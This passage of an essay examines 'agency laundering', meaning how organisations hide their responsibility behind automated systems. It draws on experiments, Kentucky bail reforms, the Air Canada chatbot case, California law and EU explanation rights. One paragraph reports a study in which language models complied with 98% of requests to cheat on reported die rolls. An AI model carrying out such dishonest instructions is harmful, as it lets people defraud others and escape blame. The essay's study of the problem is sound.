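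Ben Wagner has shown how easily this can happen when a human supposedly supervises a system. The supervisor may have too little training or time to decide, or so many cases that they stop paying attention. Such people, he writes, "have responsibility but little agency". Under the definition, they are part of the cause but lack capacity responsibility, so they can't be morally responsible for the outcome.

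Rubel and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop, like a machine, can be a means of laundering. They give the example of a self-driving car whose human supervisor has too little time to react, but don't work through all the conditions. A hypothetical welfare office can illustrate them. An official must approve each of the software's recommendations to stop someone's benefits. She has thirty seconds per case, can't see the software's reasons, and gets a poor appraisal if she overrules it often. The office is responsible for its decisions (1) and gives her a part in them (2). It assures claimants that a trained official reviews every case (3), which obscures that it has arranged for the reviews to be worthless (4). A claimant who complains learns that an official looked at the case and agreed, but never learns why the office set up the review this way (5).

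If the official had enough time, the relevant information and real power to refuse, the same assurance would be true and the arrangement would be ordinary delegation. A human's presence is therefore very weak evidence of whether an organisation is laundering its agency.

Elish's idea also covers the harm to the person who takes the blame, which the definition leaves aside. The scheming chair's committee members got the result they wanted, but the official in the welfare office may take the blame for decisions that she had no real chance to change. Her complaint is separate from the claimant's. A moral crumple zone can also form without any laundering, for instance when newspapers blame a driver before the manufacturer has said anything.

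### Is it more than deception?

The objection that "agency laundering" is just a metaphor is easy to answer, because anyone could replace the phrase with a meaningless label and still apply the five conditions. Rubel and colleagues add that the concept helps with hard cases such as Facebook's and Uber's. But the disputes over those cases showed that applying the conditions often identifies the right question without answering it.

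A more serious objection is that laundering is just deception combined with a breach of the duty to explain oneself. Rubel and colleagues would reply, as they did about Chair, that laundering also keeps people from demanding an account at all.

But an ordinary lie can have the same effect. Suppose the chair, acting alone, abolishes phlogiston studies and tells everyone that the dean ordered it. The colleagues will complain to the dean and be no closer to learning the chair's reasons than they were in the original story. This isn't laundering, because the dean had no part in the decision. People can therefore commit the wrong of preventing others from demanding an account without laundering, and laundering is distinguished by its method.

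The method still matters in practice. The dean can deny having given any order, whereas the committee did meet and vote. The chair can truthfully say "the committee decided", so the chair wouldn't be breaking a rule against lying, and checking the minutes wouldn't reveal the laundering. Embezzlement is a kind of theft, but it has its own name because of how the thief gets access to the money, and agency laundering seems to deserve its own name for a similar reason.

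### Laundering by accident

It is also unclear whether laundering has to be intentional. The two chairs do much the same things and differ mainly in their aims, which suggests that laundering depends on motive. But Rubel and colleagues say in their chapter that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, although its moral importance needs more thought.

The two positions are consistent, because wanting an outcome is different from wanting to hide that one wanted it. A chair's purpose in forming the committee matters to condition (5), since an account has to give the chair's actual reasons. None of the conditions requires the chair to want to hide those reasons. Another chair might fill the committee with opponents of phlogiston studies while sincerely believing that they are the best people for the job. If their opposition is the real reason for the choice, the chair's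 honest explanation is false, and the department is as badly informed as in the original case.

*The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023), a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, describes a more common kind of accident. Organisations often explain an opaque system in simple terms that make it sound like a person, usually innocently, to help people understand a decision. But saying that "the algorithm decides" attributes the organisation's agency to something that has none, and makes it harder for the people affected to challenge the result. Johnston thinks that explanations can close responsibility gaps, but only if they avoid shifting agency in this way. An essay on AIhub similarly describes calling systems autonomous as "a linguistic mechanism for deflecting responsibility".

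A bank clerk might tell an applicant, "The algorithm decided that you were too great a risk." If the clerk had instead said, "We refuse anyone who scores below 600, and you scored 580," the applicant would know that the bank had set a limit and could ask why. The first wording alone doesn't amount to laundering, because condition (5) isn't met if the applicant asks who chose the limit and the bank gives its reasons. The condition is met if the wording leaves the applicant unaware that the bank made a choice it could explain.

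Accidental cases are the best evidence that laundering is more than a kind of lying. The clerk may believe what they say and not intend to deceive anyone, but the applicant still loses the chance to question the bank's reasons. A critic could answer that the bank was just careless about its duty to explain. That may be the right judgment of the bank's conduct, since carelessness is usually less blameworthy than a scheme like the chair's, but the applicant loses the same chance in both cases.

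## What does the idea mean for accountability when decisions are automated?

Whether the bank's clerk is scheming or careless, the harm depends on how people react when they hear that a system made the decision. If they still ask who chose the system and why, using it has done little to hide who is responsible. In 2017, after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in fares. The president of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". This is plausible as a moral principle, but researchers have found some evidence that people can hide behind algorithms in practice.

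### Does a machine give people cover?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested the cartel office's claim in *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment with 149 people in Germany. Participants solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's pay. The agent was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made mistakes as often as participants did. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to 40 units, worth €4. That person set an amount for each possible case (own work or delegation, success or failure) without knowing which one had occurred.

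After a bad outcome, participants awarded an average of 12.96 units to a chooser who had relied on the machine, compared with 8.53 to one who had relied on their own work. Relying on another human made almost no difference (8.26 compared with 7.29). The difference for the machine was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers didn't test whether it was reliably larger than the difference for the human. Choosers didn't delegate significantly more often to the machine (56%) than to the human (46%). Condition (4) was also absent, because each case stated plainly whether the chooser had delegated, so the leniency, if it is real, doesn't depend on hiding anything.

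A machine seems to have a larger effect on the people who give it instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants one cent per point to report ten private die rolls, so always reporting a six earned the most. In the first study, of 597 people, about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to use a machine. Of those who told it exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest, compared with about 50% of those who chose example data for it to learn from and about 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

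Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" knows what they have asked for, whereas turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The dial gives the machine a part in the cheating (2) and makes the part played by the person who set it less clear (4), perhaps even to that person. Nobody asked participants to explain themselves afterwards, so condition (5) went untested. Honesty also fell among people who wrote exact rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

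In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Many human agents refused to cheat fully even though complying would have earned them more, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, complied with 98% of such requests. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A scheming chair has to find committee members who already agree, because others might refuse or complain, but wouldn't have to do this with an obedient machine.

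Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a system affects decisions by giving officials information or by protecting them from blame. Kentucky's bail courts offered a rare chance to separate the two. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. The state used a simple checklist that added up points for things like earlier failures to appear in court, then rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. Court officers could give a judge the rating over the phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. In June 2011 a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

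Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, in the cases the recommendation covered, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. If the recommendation had only conveyed information, it should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the rating. Some judges may have ignored the ratings until the law required judges to consider them, so Albright estimated that judges had previously used them in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation alone still increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

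Albright argues that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant later commits a crime, because part of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation. The results fit this, but nobody measured what the judges feared. They may instead have deferred to the legislature, or simply taken the option they didn't have to justify. If the judges did use the recommendation as cover, this helped defendants, more of whom could leave jail without paying. The judges weren't laundering their agency, since the legislature had openly introduced the recommendation.

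The Kentucky case also shows how saying "the algorithm recommended release" can obscure a deployer's own choice. The checklist could rank defendants by risk, but it couldn't determine how many should go free. The legislature chose to recommend leniency for scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

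### Who gets the blame instead?

Other experiments suggest that people blame humans more when AI is involved. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. One member was human and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which of them had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale.

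The human received 7 to 14 more points when the other member was an AI, even when participants imagined themselves in the human's place. The second study suggests this was partly because people saw the AI as less free to act on its own judgment. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

This is compatible with the leniency that Feier and colleagues found, because the people being judged in the two experiments were in different positions. The German participants chose to use the machine, whereas the loan officer works beside one that the bank provided. The scale did not include the bank, so participants who held it responsible for the arrangement could not record that. The studies therefore concern someone like the welfare official with thirty seconds per case, a possible moral crumple zone, rather than the organisation that may be laundering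 its agency.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign blame when the law doesn't allow them to blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI. In one story, an author's manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. Of the 190 people whose answers passed a check in both of their stories, 36% assigned the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the person who had used the AI and the company that offered it.

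The company often didn't receive all of the AI's share of the fault. In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of that share went to the victim or the user. Much of this is arithmetic, because if a juror removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion, everyone else's percentage grows. After the researchers allowed for that, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without the legal instruction, so some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons.

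It also matters who the blame moved to. Nguyen and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that offers the AI, but in the manuscript story the editor is the one who used a system in work they were responsible for. Blame reaches someone who owes the author an account when it moves from the AI to the editor, but not when it moves to the author, the victim in the story. After the adjustment for arithmetic, the victim's share grew in 13 of the 95 sets of answers.

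These researchers all measured conduct, rewards or blame, but none measured whether people stop asking for reasons. That is a serious omission for a theory about answering for decisions, because someone can blame a company heavily, even in court, and still never learn why it acted as it did.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for $1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, didn't allow applications after travel. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted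 the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

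The case looks like a clear example of laundering, and it meets the first three conditions. Air Canada was responsible for what it told customers about its fares (1). It used the chatbot to provide some of this information (2), and it implied that the chatbot's answers were reliable by offering it on its own website (3).

Condition (4) is much harder to establish. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, and the airline had already acknowledged the mistake. The airline was trying to escape liability for a role that was already visible. That is closer to blaming the computer, or at most an attempt at laundering that failed because Rivers rejected the airline's argument.

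Air Canada didn't give an adequate account. It provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and it didn't explain why customers should have trusted one part of its website over another. But condition (5) requires the failure to result from the obscuring, and here the airline was just silent. Its silence weakened its defence, but it never had to explain itself. Moffatt won the money, but the decision contains nothing about how Air Canada had tested the chatbot or why the airline had trusted it with questions about refunds.

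### California bars an excuse

Moffatt's case soon appeared in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to prohibit defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. The analysis quotes a BBC article that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, although the phrase was Rivers's paraphrase. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. Another analysis for the California Legislature, *AB 316*, called the bill "largely preemptive" and noted that companies accused of causing harm with AI had relied on other defences, such as free speech or the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence.

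The bill became California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed someone from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They keep every other defence and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. The earlier version that the committee analysed had no clause preserving these defences and evidence, and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might exclude such evidence.

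Companies can still use the evidence that remains admissible to make many of the excuses that worry Rubel and colleagues. A company can't argue that its system acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, which is the main claim behind the responsibility gap. That may well be true, and a law that excluded this argument would make some blameless defendants pay. A company can also blame the employee who approved the system's output, and jurors may find that persuasive if they react as Nyilasy's participants did.

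The law also doesn't oblige anyone to explain themselves. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) compared an AI system to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame for a bite to the dog. The comparison is apt, but that owner can still pay the victim without saying why they kept such an animal or let it off the lead. Plaintiffs in California must still prove every element of their case. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over documents, and a company that denies negligence will often want to describe its precautions. But it can also settle or rely on gaps in the plaintiff's evidence without giving its reasons. People like the phlogistologists, who want an explanation but haven't suffered an injury that the law recognises, can't sue at all.

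### The European right to an explanation

European law requires organisations to explain some automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a decision made solely by automated means can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a February 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their personal data. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a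 court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Houston's teachers could have used a rule like that to challenge a secret method and scores that nobody could reproduce. But the explanation it requires covers only how a score came about. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the scoring company had to provide the explanation. The customer could find out how their data affected the score without learning why the operator thought a €10 contract should depend on it. The rule also doesn't apply if a human has a genuine part in the decision.

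The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Rubel and colleagues want, because it places the duty to explain on the deployer and covers decisions in which a human takes part. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain what part the AI system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". A similar duty on Eric Loomis's judge would have gone further than the Wisconsin court's requirement of independent reasons, because the judge would have had to explain what part the risk scores played.

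It is less certain when people can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendment kept the general start date and postponed only particular duties and types of system. Article 86 isn't in the chapter whose rules were postponed, so it appears to have applied since August. But the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, now apply only from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and education. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then.

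Even at full strength, the right wouldn't necessarily expose laundering. Suppose the scheming chair had a similar duty to explain the committee's role and the main elements of its decision. The chair could truthfully reply that the committee had reviewed the curriculum, voted and cited low demand for phlogiston studies, without saying why the chair had picked those members. Similarly, a deployer could accurately describe a system's role without saying why it chose that system, who set the cut-off or which checks it decided not to pay for. Rubel and colleagues think that deployers owe their reasons for such choices, but the phrase "the main elements of the decision" is too vague to guarantee them.

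They also think that deployers owe those reasons to more people. Both European rights belong to the individual whom a decision affects, but no one made a decision about the people who were alarmed that Facebook was selling advertisers access to anti-Semites. Facebook owed the public its reasons for selling categories it hadn't checked. How far this duty extends is open to argument. A court or school district acts for the public and should expect its questions, but a small business that uses software to sort job applications may owe an explanation only to the applicants.

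A law could require public bodies, at least, to publish their reasons for adopting a system and for setting it up as they did. This law would have the same weakness as the requirement of independent reasons, since officials could publish respectable reasons that weren't their real ones. But journalists, auditors and the people affected could compare the published reasons with the contracts, the budgets and what the officials did next, which they couldn't do if they had only an explanation of how the software works.
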